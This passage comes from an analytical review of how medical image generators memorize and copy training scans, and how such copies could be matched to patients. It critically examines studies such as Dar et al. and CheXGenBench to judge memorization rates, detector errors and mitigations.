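Mayo Clinic, where Schwarz works, stressed that the face-matching risk applies only to scans in public research databases, and that researchers typically must agree in writing not to identify participants before they get access. If a hospital puts a generator online without such an agreement, anyone who receives a copied scan from it can try to match the scan to a patient.

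### Scans of other body parts

In *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images*, Ueda, Ogawa and Ishida (2024) aimed to catch scans filed under the wrong patient by matching scout images, the flat overview pictures a CT scanner takes before the main scan. They trained a network on images from 732 patients, then compared each of 1,291 follow-up images with first images from 4,808 patients outside the training set. The closest match was correct for about 91% of the follow-up images, and the right patient was among the top ten matches for 97%. The closest match was correct for 86% when the two scanners came from different manufacturers, against 93% when they came from the same one. The images had pixels of 2 by 2 millimetres, so even a rather coarse picture of the trunk can identify someone.

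The evidence on eye images is less clear. Bajar and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Nebbia and others in which embeddings from general medical encoders retrieved images of the same patient among retinal photographs and OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina). Other researchers have since asked whether the encoders partly matched images by how they were taken rather than by patient. A generator could also copy the look of a particular camera, but that would link the image to a clinic, not a person.

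It is hard to identify people from close-up photographs of skin lesions because the photographs show so little of the patient. For patients who were not in the training data, no method that Dombrowski and colleagues tested exceeded an AUC of 0.55 (0.5 is guessing) at recognising a second photograph of the same person. This breaks the chain at step 2 for an attacker who has a photograph of another lesion, but it doesn't protect a patient if the attacker has the original photograph, since a close copy will still resemble it.

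### What is left to learn for someone who already has a scan

Unless they match faces, attackers must already have a scan of a patient to recognise a copy as that patient's. Packhäuser and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an attacker could get the scan from a stolen CD, an accidental release by a radiology practice or a data breach at a hospital or insurer.

If the attacker already has the scan that the generator copied, along with the radiologist's report, the match adds only that the hospital trained the generator on that scan. This reveals little about the patient if the training set is a general archive, but more if it is specialised, as in the example of the insurer and the lung cancer clinic. In a similar example from Tonekaboni and colleagues, a researcher has a piece of a tissue slide from a known patient, and a public model trained on breast cancer patients responds to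 it as it does to its training images. The researcher can then infer that the patient was in the cancer cohort, even if the slide shows only a small patch of tissue.

The attacker may also have the scan without the report, and could then learn the diagnosis from the prompt. If the hospital takes its prompts from real reports and publishes each synthetic image with its prompt, a copy of the patient's scan may come with a description of their disease. The description may be wrong, because a generator can copy one patient's scan when prompted with another patient's report. A prompt with rare wording is better evidence because it is more likely to produce a copy of the scan it belongs to.

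More often, the attacker has a different scan of the patient, like the former clinic employee with a two-year-old X-ray. Packhäuser and colleagues' results suggest that even a scan taken twelve years before the copied one could be enough for a match. The copy can also show more than the attacker's scan. If the generator produces whole 3D scans, an attacker with a single slice could obtain the rest of the head.

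Packhäuser and colleagues hypothesize that an attacker could identify a patient without starting from a name. An identity network could find the same unknown patient in several datasets. Each dataset might list different details, such as age in one and treatment in another, and the combination could be enough to identify the patient. The researchers did not test this.

An attacker usually learns less from matching a generator's output to a patient than from matching a scan in a real research database. Research databases store diagnoses, cognitive scores and genetic data alongside the scans, and Schwarz and colleagues list these among the things a match could expose. A synthetic image comes at most with its prompt or label. A hospital can therefore limit what a match reveals by leaving out the original report texts, even if it can't prevent copies.

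### A brain MRI returned for a generic prompt

Tonekaboni and colleagues sort leaks by what someone must know about a patient beforehand and by what the model then reveals. In one of their scenarios, a generator trained on de-identified brain MRIs of European patients returns a near-replica of a training scan. The user had made only a generic request for an axial T1-weighted MRI (a horizontal slice in a common type of scan) with slight motion blur.

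The near-replica, which also shows signs of disease, completes the first two steps of the chain. The chain stops there for now because the user has no named scan to compare with the near-replica.

Suppose the user posts the images online, and an employee of an imaging centre compares them with the centre's archive. If the archive resembles the one in Jena and contains the patient, the top-ranked person would probably be the right one. But the patient may never have visited the centre, in which case the search would rank a stranger first. To help tell these cases apart, the employee can check the similarity score. In Heinrich's tests, slices from the same person had an average score of 10.4%, and slices from different people 0.6%. These averages suggest that a true match would often stand out, but they don't show how high the top score among several thousand strangers can be.

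If the match is right, the employee learns what the slice shows. The prompt here reveals nothing more because it mentions no disease, but details about the training data may. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that the risk rises if the user knows, for example, that the scans came from a particular hospital's tumour clinic, and rises further if membership inference confirms that the patient's scan was among them. A company that describes its training data in detail, as good documentation requires, therefore gives attackers useful information.

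This scenario is hypothetical. None of the studies above went all the way from a synthetic image to a patient's name, and none reports a real case of someone doing so. The lack of reported cases is only weakly reassuring, because someone who downloads a synthetic dataset and compares it with their own archive leaves no trace that the hospital could notice.

The user in the scenario needed no information about the patient, which matters when deciding whether to release the model. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend broader testing and stricter access for models that leak to such users than for models that leak only to someone with inside information from a clinic. The hospital can't control who holds old scans of its patients, so it has to rely mainly on preventing the model from copying scans and on removing identifying features, such as faces, before training.

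## Copying in generators trained from scratch

Much of what researchers know about copying by medical image generators comes from a 2025 study by Dar and colleagues in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. They trained latent diffusion models from random weights on four collections of scans, generated new scans with each model and counted the copies of training scans. The models took no prompts or labels, so the copies were ordinary random outputs and not the result of an attack.

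### Results by dataset

Dar and colleagues trained seven generators on four collections of scans. The smallest had 242 cubes cut from heart CT scans, each around a plaque (a deposit in the artery wall), and the others were knee MRIs, brain MRIs and chest X-rays. They used two popular public codebases, MedDiff and MONAI, for the three-dimensional scans and a two-dimensional version of MONAI for the X-rays. Each generator produced as many synthetic scans as it had training scans. A detector trained on the same data then compared embeddings to find copies.

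| Training data | Generator | Training scans memorized | Synthetic scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT: 242 cubes, 51 patients | MedDiff | 43.8% | 91.7% |
| Heart CT | MONAI | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI: 904 scans | MedDiff | 40.2% | 76.1% |
| Knee MRI | MONAI | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI: 1,000 scans, 443 patients | MedDiff | 24.8% | 37.3% |
| Brain MRI | MONAI | 30.8% | 51.0% |
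| Chest X-ray: 10,000 images, 2,587 patients | MONAI | 32.6% | 54.5% |

The share of copies is higher than the share of memorized scans because a generator can return the same scan many times.

The study reports that the models memorized 37.2% of the patient data and that 68.7% of the synthetic scans were copies. These figures are unweighted averages of the seven rows, so the 242 heart cubes count twice and the 10,000 X-rays once. Weighting every scan equally would give about 34% and 58%. The figures are also shares of scans rather than patients. The X-ray collection has about four images per person, so the share of patients with at least one memorized X-ray could be well above a third.

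The share of training images found to be memorized also depends on how many images the generator produces. Dar and colleagues found copies of 21% of the training set among 5,000 synthetic X-rays, 33% among 10,000, and 46% among 20,000. The share of synthetic images that were copies stayed between 54% and 55%, so it is better for comparing generators. A hospital that wants to know how many patients a release would expose has to count the memorized scans in a sample as large as the release.

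### How well the figures hold up

The detector makes mistakes in both directions. With as many synthetic scans as in the table, its false-alarm rate on scans that the generator had never trained on was 2.2% for brain MRI and 5.9% for X-rays. In the manual check of 100 pairs per generator, it found 81% of the brain copies and 83% of the X-ray copies. A standard correction allows for both errors:

$$m=\frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

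Here $f$ is the share of scans that the detector flagged, $a$ is its false-alarm rate and $s$ is the share of real copies it finds. For the X-rays this gives (32.6 − 5.9)/(83.3 − 5.9), or about 34%, and for the MONAI brain scans about 36%. Both are slightly higher than the uncorrected figures, so false alarms do not explain the result. The corrected figures are rough because they rest on few hand-labelled pairs.

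The heart and knee collections have the highest copying rates and the weakest checks. Dar and colleagues did not run the detector on unused scans from these collections, and the small number of held-out scans makes false alarms more likely.

How the detector was trained affects the estimate more than these errors do. Contrastive training pushes apart the scans in each batch, and when Dar and colleagues halved the batch size from 64 to 32, the estimate for X-rays fell from 32.6% to 10.8%. For the MONAI brain scans, using a batch of 2 instead of 10 halved the estimate to 15.4%. The researchers argue that detectors trained on small batches miss copies, which fits the manual check. But a hospital that used the smaller batch for X-rays would have reported a third as much memorization, with no sign in the result that the estimate might be too low. Retraining the detector on 20,000 X-rays instead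 of 10,000 had a smaller effect, lowering the estimated share of copies from 54.5% to 51.4% for what appears to be the same generator.

Estimates also vary between studies. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models for Brain MRI* describes an earlier study by Dar's group in which models copied 59% of the heart data and 33% of the knee data. In the later study, the two rates are about the same. The finding that these generators copied a large part of their training data looks solid, but the exact percentages look less certain.

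### How close the copies were

Two experts graded random samples of the copies that the detector found in MONAI's output. They counted a copy as exact if it differed from the training scan only in rotation, flipping, contrast or brightness.

One expert judged 6 of the 50 X-ray copies to be exact, and the other judged 13 to be exact. Most of the rest had small structural differences. The heart CT copies were closer to the originals, and the experts graded 16 and 22 of the 25 as exact. They disagreed sharply on the brain MRI copies, where one called none of the 25 exact and the other called 12 exact. The brain copies often lacked vessels or had a blurred border between grey and white matter.

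A missing vessel probably does little to protect the patient, because the copy still shows the larger structures that identify people in chest X-rays. Such differences may matter more for what an attacker learns after matching the copy to a patient. In some heart CT copies, the calcified plaque differed from that in the training scan, so the copy would mislead an attacker about the patient's disease.

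MedDiff's copies of brain scans would be of little use to anyone because they contained severe artefacts and shared only their overall structure with the training scans. The 37.3% in MedDiff's row of the table is therefore not comparable with the 83% or 92% for the heart.

### Dataset size and training time

Dar and colleagues varied the number of training scans in two ways. In one set of runs, every model made the same number of passes through its data (3,000 for X-rays and 2,000 for brain MRI). In the other, every model trained for the same number of steps, so models with more scans processed each one less often.

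| Training scans | Memorized, same number of passes | Memorized, same number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 X-rays | 54.7% (about 2,700 scans) | 54.7% |
| 10,000 X-rays | 33.2% (about 3,300) | 11.2% |
| 20,000 X-rays | 17.7% (about 3,500) | 5.7% |
| 1,000 brain MRIs | 14.3% (143) | 28.4% |
| 2,000 brain MRIs | 12.8% (255) | 8.6% |
| 5,000 brain MRIs | 7.4% (368) | 4.2% |

With the same number of passes over the data, a larger dataset lowered each scan's risk of being memorized but raised the total number memorized. A hospital that adds patients and extends training to match may therefore expose more people. If it keeps the number of training steps fixed, the share of scans memorized falls much faster. The 5.7% for 20,000 X-rays is below the 9.5% of unused X-rays that the detector flagged when it searched 20,000 synthetic ones, so that model may have copied hardly anything.

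The table also shows the effect of longer training. The run with 5,000 X-rays is the same in both columns, so 3,000 passes through 5,000 images took 100,000 steps. The model with 10,000 X-rays must then have trained for 200,000 steps in one column and 100,000 in the other. Doubling the number of steps nearly tripled the memorized share, from 11.2% to 33.2%.

In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz trained generators on sets of different sizes for 150,000 steps each and counted copies of one marked X-ray among 30,000 outputs. With 875 training X-rays, they found 47 copies, more than the 34 expected if a generator returned training scans at random. The count fell to 5 with 1,750 X-rays, 1 with 3,500, and none with 7,001 or more. Copying declined at smaller dataset sizes than in Dar's experiments, but the two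 results are hard to compare because following a single scan gives a noisy estimate and the generators and definitions of a copy were different.

### Augmentation and network size

Data augmentation means altering the training images at random so that the model rarely gets exactly the same one twice. Dar and colleagues flipped each scan with a probability of one half on every pass, and rotated it by up to 5 degrees with the same probability. In separate runs, they varied the network's size. For X-rays, the small, standard and large versions had 25, 171 and 270 million trainable weights. The table shows the share of training scans that the MONAI models memorized.

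| Training data | Standard | With augmentation | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT | 40.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 35.1% |
| Knee MRI | 48.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 45.8% |
| Brain MRI | 30.8% | 6.3% | 13.4% | 27.2% |
| Chest X-ray | 32.6% | 5.6% | 5.1% | 30.9% |

For X-rays, augmentation reduced the memorized share to 5.6%, about the same as the detector's 5.9% false-alarm rate. This test therefore can't distinguish the augmented model from one that copies nothing, though a few of the flagged images could still be real copies. Several of the flagged X-rays were missing a wire or had a blur in place of the letter "L" in the corner. Dar and colleagues think this happens because the model averages over many versions of the same scan.

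The drop in copying for brain MRI is less encouraging because augmentation also made the synthetic brains unrealistic, and a generator that produces unrealistic brains will not produce convincing copies either. The knee scans were slightly blurry with or without augmentation.

For X-rays, a small network reduced copying about as well as augmentation, but it may lower image quality more. When Dombrowski and Kainz trained six networks on 1,770 X-rays, the two smallest made no copies of the marked scan, but their FID (lower is better) was 43.6 and 78.7, against 32.7 for the largest. In Dar's runs, networks larger than the standard size did not copy more, perhaps because the standard network was already large enough to store the scans. With the heart data, neither augmentation nor a smaller network reduced copying much; even the small network had 68 million weights for 242 cubes.

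### Why quality scores did not reveal the copying

FID and MS-SSIM can both miss copying because neither compares a synthetic scan with its closest training scan. A set of copies gets a good FID because its summary statistics are nearly the same as those of the scans it came from. MS-SSIM, the usual measure of diversity, compares synthetic images only with each other, so copies of scans from a hundred different patients appear as diverse as the originals.

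In Dar's X-ray experiment, FID improved for about 33,000 steps and then fluctuated without a trend, while the number of memorized scans kept growing. Training ran for 200,000 steps, so most of it increased memorization without improving the images as measured by FID. For heart CT and brain MRI, FID followed no clear pattern. FID was also about the same for the two brain generators for most of the training, although radiologists found MONAI's images much better.

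Choosing a model by its FID can favour copying. In the experiments by Dombrowski and Kainz, the generator trained on 1,750 X-rays had an FID of 29.3 against held-out images, better than the 39.4 of the generator trained on 28,007. Comparing FID on training images with FID on held-out images does not reliably reveal copying either. A model trained on small retina pictures scored 5.9 on training images and 19.7 on held-out images, and copied its marked image freely. A model trained on small pneumonia X-rays had a wider gap, 9.5 and 28.4, but produced only 2 copies, when a model that only copied would have produced about 11.

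Testing how well synthetic images train other networks can mislead in the same way, because copies of real images would also do well. In *Beware of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Medical Images*, Akbar, Wang and Eklund (2023) report becoming suspicious when networks trained on synthetic brain scans outlined tumours as well as networks trained on real ones. They list nine earlier papers on medical diffusion models, seven of which do not mention memorization.

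### Diffusion models compared with GANs

Before diffusion models, most medical image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator improves only through the discriminator's feedback and never receives a training image directly. Akbar and colleagues expected this to limit copying. A diffusion model, by contrast, learns to restore the training images themselves.

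One study trained StyleGAN and a diffusion model on brain tumour MRI slices and on chest X-rays of young children. For each of 1,000 synthetic images, it recorded the highest pixel correlation with any training image, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the averages.

| Training data | Diffusion: correlation | StyleGAN: correlation | Diffusion: FID | StyleGAN: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, 23,478 slices | 0.985 | 0.930 | 15.9 | 44.9 |
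| Brain MRI, 91,271 slices | 0.957 | 0.919 | 27.5 | 25.3 |
| X-ray, 1,300 images | 0.879 | 0.838 | 57.5 | 54.7 |
| X-ray, 5,216 images | 0.853 | 0.844 | 53.8 | 33.1 |

The diffusion model's outputs were closer to its training images than StyleGAN's were in all four cases, although the diffusion model had fewer trainable weights. The model with the strongest signs of copying also had the best FID in the table. The gap between the generators was widest for the smaller brain set, whose 23,478 slices came from only 313 patients. Neighbouring slices of one brain are very similar, so the set is effectively much smaller than its slice count.

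These averages do not show how many images were copies, because Akbar and colleagues set no threshold for counting an image as a copy. Correlation also rises when images are more typical. The diffusion model's images correlated more strongly than StyleGAN's even with test images that neither model had trained on, so copying does not explain the whole gap. For the full X-ray set, the difference of 0.009 is too small to support a conclusion.

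Dar and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, at least for X-rays. Radiologists rated images from their X-ray GAN close to those from the diffusion model, yet the detector flagged only 3.2% of the GAN's training scans, which is within the false-alarm rate. Their GAN for three-dimensional scans also had low rates, but its images were unrealistic, so those rates are weak evidence.

Dar and colleagues also write in their published abstract that latent diffusion models memorize more than autoencoders, but the results in their supplement contradict this. The autoencoder they tested compresses a scan into a sequence of codes and learns to generate such sequences with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It memorized 50% of the heart data, 58% of the knee data and 40% of the brain data, more than either diffusion model in each case. It made no copies of the X-rays,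 but the X-ray images it generated were poor. Replacing a diffusion model with another kind of generator therefore does not guarantee that copying will stop.

*Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tested whether a GAN's output reveals which images it was trained on. Teams received 10,000 synthetic lung CT slices and 6,400 real ones labelled as used or not used in training, then had to classify another 2,140 real slices. All the ranked entries did slightly worse than guessing. This is reassuring for anyone who releases only images from such a GAN, but the teams did not have the model's weights, so the result does not cover releasing the model itself. In the 2025 contest, several teams identified which subset of the training data a diffusion model's images came from with over 98% accuracy. That task is easier because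 it involves whole groups of scans, so the two results do not show that diffusion models leak more than GANs.

In another part of the 2026 contest, teams submitted their own generators. Regina, Arnaud and Cisneros (2026), in *DS@GT ARC*, report that filtering generally reduced similarity to the training scans but that patient re-identification scores persisted. This score is the share of training patients who are the closest match for at least one synthetic slice. Every slice has a closest patient, even if it shows entirely new anatomy, so a varied set of new images would also score badly. The persistent scores are therefore weak evidence that anyone could identify a patient.

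### Three newer generators on heart MRI

*Balancing Fidelity, Utility, and Privacy in Synthetic Cardiac MRI Generation* (Edirisooriya et al., 2026) compared a diffusion model that works on pixels, a latent diffusion model and a flow-matching model. Flow matching also turns noise into an image, but it learns which direction to move at each moment instead of what noise to remove. All three models generated heart MRI slices from an outline of the heart's chambers and muscle.

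A membership inference test had an AUC of 0.60 for the pixel model, 0.58 for the latent model and 0.60 for flow matching. Edirisooriya and colleagues consider these values close enough to 0.5 to call the models robust against re-identification, which membership inference does not measure. An AUC of 0.60 is still a small leak, and because it is an average, the test could still confidently identify a few patients as part of the training data.

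The study also measured the distance from each synthetic image to its closest training image. Flow matching had the largest average distance and the latent model the smallest, although the latent model had the lowest AUC. Without the same measurements for held-out scans, nobody can tell whether any of these distances is too small. The pixel model trained for 400 passes and the flow-matching model for 100, so a difference between them may come from training length. The study gives a hospital little reason to prefer one of the three models on privacy grounds.

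### How far the results apply to fine-tuned models

The direction of these effects probably carries over to fine-tuning, but the percentages may not. More passes over the training data should increase copying, and training on more scans should lower the risk for each, since Favero and colleagues found the same two phases when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on everyday pictures.

One reason is the length of training. The X-ray model that memorized a third of its data had processed each image about 3,000 times, compared with 28 times for RoentGen-v2. The hospital with 3,000 X-rays would fall in between, at about 620 passes. In Dar's closest run, which used 20,000 X-rays and about 750 passes, the result was below the false-alarm rate. But the hospital has far fewer scans, and in Dar's experiments the memorized share was higher for smaller sets at the same number of passes.

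The other reason is that users can prompt a fine-tuned text-to-image model for a particular kind of patient, whereas Dar's models produced random scans. When prompted with rare reports, the fine-tuned text-to-image generator in Dombrowski and Kainz's study reproduced marked scans about as often as a perfect copier would have. We can therefore infer little from a low rate of copies among random outputs about what a well-chosen prompt can retrieve.

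Akbar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model pretrained on a large public dataset may lead to less memorization than training from scratch. They did not test this, and any benefit would have to outweigh the effect of prompts.

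## Copying in fine-tuned text-to-image generators

Several studies of fine-tuned medical generators report signs of copying, and one flagged two thirds of its synthetic images as suspected copies. But the three studies with the most striking results did not run their tests on people the generator had never trained on, so it is unclear how many of the suspected copies are real.

### Eleven generators of chest X-rays

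The largest study, *CheXGenBench* (Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), benchmarked 11 text-to-image models. The researchers fine-tuned nine public models on 237,388 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, making 20 passes through the data. They used full fine-tuning for the six models with fewer than a billion weights and LoRA at rank 32 for the three larger ones. The other two models, RadEdit and LLM-CXR, already generated X-rays, and the researchers used them as released.

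To test privacy, the researchers picked 2,000 training X-rays and had each model generate ten images from each X-ray's caption, with different starting noise. The identity network of Packhäuser and colleagues then scored each synthetic image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to show the same patient as the X-ray. For each X-ray, they kept the highest of the ten scores and treated anything above 0.85 as high risk. The table also gives two quality measures, FID (lower is better) and prompt alignment, the similarity between an image and its caption (higher is better).

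| Model | Training | Average best score | X-rays above 0.85, of 2,000 | FID | Prompt alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Full | 0.539 | 434 | 125 | 0.36 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Full | 0.572 | 498 | 119 | 0.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Full | 0.533 | 454 | 195 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Full | 0.503 | 392 | 187 | 0.20 |
| PixArt-Sigma | Full | 0.548 | 442 | 60 | 0.70 |
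| Sana | Full | 0.551 | 442 | 54 | 0.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | LoRA | 0.365 | 236 | 91 | 0.04 |
| Lumina 2.0 | LoRA | 0.513 | 223 | 101 | 0.12 |
| Flux.1-Dev | LoRA | 0.404 | 196 | 122 | 0.04 |
| RadEdit | As released | 0.481 | 380 | 70 | 0.68 |
| LLM-CXR | As released | 0.537 | 419 | 71 | 0.32 |

Between 10% and 25% of the synthetic X-rays passed the threshold, depending on the model, and every model had a top score above 0.99. Pairs of real X-rays from the same patient scored 0.59 on average, and several models' average scores come close to this. Dutt and colleagues' results do not support the conclusion they draw from this similarity, that an average synthetic image carries a similar re-identification risk to an authentic scan.

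### How many of the matches could be false

The benchmark has no scores for pairs of different patients, or for images generated from captions outside the training set, so we can't tell how many of the 2,000 X-rays would have passed the threshold if the generator had copied nothing. Even a low rate of false matches adds up over ten attempts per X-ray, as it does when a detector compares one image with a whole archive. If nothing were copied and the attempts were independent, a 1.0% chance of a new image scoring above 0.85 would be enough to produce the 196 matches of Flux, and a 2.8% chance would produce the 498 of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

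Such rates are plausible. When Packhäuser and colleagues tested their network on three collections of X-rays, it wrongly matched between 1.8% and 3.7% of the pairs that came from different patients. Their cut-off may have been lower than 0.85, which would produce more false matches. But an image generated from a patient's report should show the same disease and tubes or wires as the patient's X-ray, so it is more likely to match by accident than a random X-ray from another patient. The ten attempts are also not fully independent, which reduces the total. False matches could account for anything from a small part of the flagged X-rays to nearly all of them.

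The comparison with real patients is also flawed because the figure of 0.59 is an average over single pairs, while the generators' figures are averages of the best of ten attempts. Taking the best of ten raises the score. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, a single attempt would average 0.50 and the best of ten would average 0.91. For a fair comparison, the researchers could have averaged all ten synthetic scores, or compared each real X-ray with ten others of the same patient and kept the highest score. The average synthetic image must have scored below the figures in the table, and so even further below 0.59.

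The real pairs also scored surprisingly low, averaging 0.59. The same network had recognised over 92% of same-patient pairs in ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, which suggests that it works less well on MIMIC-CXR and may miss both real matches and copies. The test also compared each synthetic image only with the X-ray whose caption had produced it, so it would not have counted a copy of another patient's scan. The number of copies could therefore be higher than the number of flagged X-rays as well as lower.

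Dutt and colleagues point out that the number of high-risk X-rays hardly depended on image quality. Stable Diffusion 2 had the worst FID and 454 flagged X-rays, while Sana had the best FID and 442. They take this to mean that even poor generators endanger privacy, but one would also expect similar counts if many of the matches were accidental. The benchmark's other two privacy measures do not resolve this because they give conflicting results. Sana's images were the furthest from the training X-rays in pixel distance but the closest in the embedding of a network trained on X-rays.

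The amount of training is another reason for doubt. Dar and colleagues found that a model had memorized a third of its 10,000 training X-rays after about 3,000 passes through them. The benchmark models were trained for 20 passes through a set more than 20 times as large, so they should copy much less, except perhaps for scans with unusual captions.

The best evidence that some of the matches are real comes from a side experiment on captions. The main runs used captions that a language model had rewritten from the radiologists' reports. With the original MIMIC-CXR captions, the average best score rose from 0.539 to 0.725 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 0.572 to 0.721 for version 1.5, and from 0.533 to 0.687 for version 2. The network and the number of attempts were the same, so accidental matches alone would not easily explain the difference. However, the figures need checking, because the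 study reports 0.725 ± 0.71 for version 1.4, and scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5.

Dutt and colleagues also report that synthetic X-rays with signs of disease had notably higher scores than healthy ones, though they give no numbers. This fits the evidence that rare captions make copying more likely. But a report that describes a disease in detail also limits what the image can look like, which makes accidental matches more likely.

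### A comparison with unseen images

The missing comparison would have taken little extra work, because the benchmark includes a test set of 5,034 X-rays that the nine models did not train on. Generating ten images from each of 2,000 captions in that set would have shown how often the network matches an image to a patient the model never trained on, as long as no patient was in both the training and test sets.

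Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, trained a diffusion model on 8,012 photographs of skin lesions, using diagnostic classes instead of text, and generated 275,472 images. Of these, 754 (0.27%) had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with a training photograph. Among 1,512 real photographs that the model had not trained on, 3.5% were that similar to a training photograph. Skin lesions often look alike, so a similarity of 0.95 is not a sign of copying in this collection.

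Seven synthetic images reached a similarity of 0.97, which none of the unseen photographs did, so those seven should be inspected. The rest may also include copies, because the embedding comes from a general-purpose network and, at that cut-off, matched at most 10% of pairs of real photographs of the same lesion.

### Whether LoRA reduces copying

In the X-ray benchmark, the three LoRA models had between 196 and 236 high-risk X-rays, and the six fully fine-tuned models had between 392 and 498. LoRA may leave a model with less capacity to memorize, as Dutt and colleagues suggest, but the LoRA models also learned the task badly. Their FID was between 91 and 122, compared with 54 and 60 for the two best fully fine-tuned models, and diagnostic classifiers trained only on images from Flux did worse than guessing on 11 of 14 findings. The LoRA models' images also had little to do with the captions,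 and an image that doesn't match a patient's report is unlikely to resemble that patient's X-ray.

A hospital would want a better generator than these, but improving a LoRA model by raising its rank may also make it copy more of its training images. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 improved the FID of Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 91 to 75, but the researchers did not repeat the privacy test at the higher rank. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that LoRA models memorize more as the rank increases.

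Bourou, Castaño Segade and colleagues (2025) offer a fairer comparison in *Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models*, because they applied several methods to one base model, Stable Diffusion 2. They fine-tuned it on microscope images of breast cancer cells grown in a laboratory. Like Favero and colleagues, they trained pairs of models on separate sets of images and checked whether outputs from the same starting noise resembled each other or each model's own training images.

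With ten training images, every method led to memorization. With LoRA, the outputs of the two models began to converge at 50 images and looked less like the training images. SVDiff, which changes even fewer parameters than LoRA, gave a similar result. Neither full fine-tuning nor training only the attention layers generalized well, even with larger training sets. Bourou and colleagues found no significant difference in image quality between the methods, so poor image quality does not explain LoRA's advantage.

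This supports the idea that LoRA reduces copying, but it does not mean that 50 scans are enough. Patients differ in anatomy, so their scans vary more than images of laboratory cells do. The study also reports how similarities were distributed but does not count copies.

### Markers that replace names and dates

Before releasing MIMIC-CXR, its curators replaced names, dates and other identifying details in the reports with a row of underscores. Dutt (2025) argues in *The Devil is in the Prompts* that these markers make copying more likely. They appear in 21,373 different captions.

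Dutt studied RadEdit, whose training data included MIMIC-CXR. Dutt scored every distinct caption with the measure of Wen and colleagues, the gap between the noise predictions with and without the prompt, and called the top 1% of captions "memorized". This rule labels 1% of the captions as memorized however much or little the model copies, but the ranking can show which captions affect the model most. Within the top captions, the marker consistently contributed more to the gap than any other token.

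One of these captions compares a chest X-ray with an earlier one, whose date the curators had apparently deleted, and then describes a patient with lung cancer. RadEdit produced nearly the same image from this caption regardless of the starting noise. It produced varied images from a lower-scoring caption about a chest tube and a feeding tube.

Dutt then tried to break the link by deleting the markers or replacing them with random words or numbers, and measured how much 50 images generated from the same caption differed from one another. Their mean distance was 0.38 with the original caption and between 0.42 and 0.45 after the changes. Dutt considers this nearly unchanged and concludes that developers have to fix the problem during training. The study doesn't give the mean distance for an ordinary caption, which would make it easier to judge how small the effect is.

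The small effect also casts doubt on whether the markers cause the copying. If a marker triggered the copying of a particular scan, deleting it should make the images much more varied. A token that appears in more than 21,000 captions cannot single out one scan by itself, although it could in combination with the words around it. Another possible explanation is that captions that mention an earlier X-ray tend to belong to patients with several X-rays in the collection, so the model trained on their anatomy more often. Dutt did not test this.

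More importantly, the study measures whether images generated from one caption resemble each other, not whether any of them matches a training image. Carlini and colleagues also looked for repeats, but then checked their candidates against the training set. This check matters even more for X-rays, because they all look fairly similar and a long report leaves the generator little freedom to vary the image. Some of the "memorized" captions may therefore produce repetitive images that don't show a real patient.

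In the caption experiment in *CheXGenBench*, the rewritten captions left out the markers and were also more descriptive. Identity scores fell, which is consistent with a role for the markers, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

Despite this result, editing prompts can reduce copying in some cases. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) studies prompts known to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce training images. Adding random tokens lowered the similarity to the training image from 0.88 to 0.53, and weakening the network's attention to the prompt lowered it to 0.21.

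### Eye photographs in Jena

The study closest to the situation of a hospital with limited data comes from Jena University Hospital. In *Ensuring data protection for eye images*, Uschmann, Spreckelsen and Festag (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 2,000 close-up eye photographs showing the iris, drawn at random from a public collection of 4,210 images of 704 university students.

Their method resembles DreamBooth, but each rare word stands for a group rather than one subject. The four groups were the left and right eyes of women and men, so roughly 500 photographs shared each caption. The researchers expected this to make it harder for the model to reproduce one person's eye. They trained the model for a single pass through the photographs.

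They then generated 2,000 images and ran them through a filter of their own called the Cone of Privacy. It compares each synthetic image with a reference set that contains one photograph of each eye of every student. An embedding network trained on everyday pictures measures the distances. If $\delta$ is the distance to the closest reference photograph, the image passes only if at least 60 reference photographs, including the closest, lie within a distance of

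$$(1+0.17)\,\delta$$

If the closest photograph is at a distance of 0.10, the image passes when at least 60 photographs are within 0.117, because no single one then stands out as the likely source. If only 20 are that close, the filter rejects the image. The limit shrinks as the closest match gets closer, so the filter always rejects an exact copy unless the reference set contains 60 identical photographs. The ratio in RELICT-NI is based on a similar idea.

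The filter flagged 1,348 of the 2,000 images and passed 652, so a hospital with the same settings would have to generate about three images for each one it keeps. The flagged images were probably not all copies, because the model had trained on each photograph only once, whereas the DreamBooth models that Wu and colleagues attacked had trained on each image 200 times. The filter is probably strict and often rejects new eyes that happen to be a little closer to one photograph than to the others.

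Uschmann and colleagues could have checked this by running the filter on photographs of people outside the collection, but they did not. They could also have done a similar check with their own data. The collection has about three photographs of each eye, and the training set was a random sample of just under half the collection, so about one eye in seven probably had no photograph in the training set. Photographs of these eyes were still in the reference set. If they were the closest matches for flagged images about as often as chance would predict, the flags would have little to do with copying.

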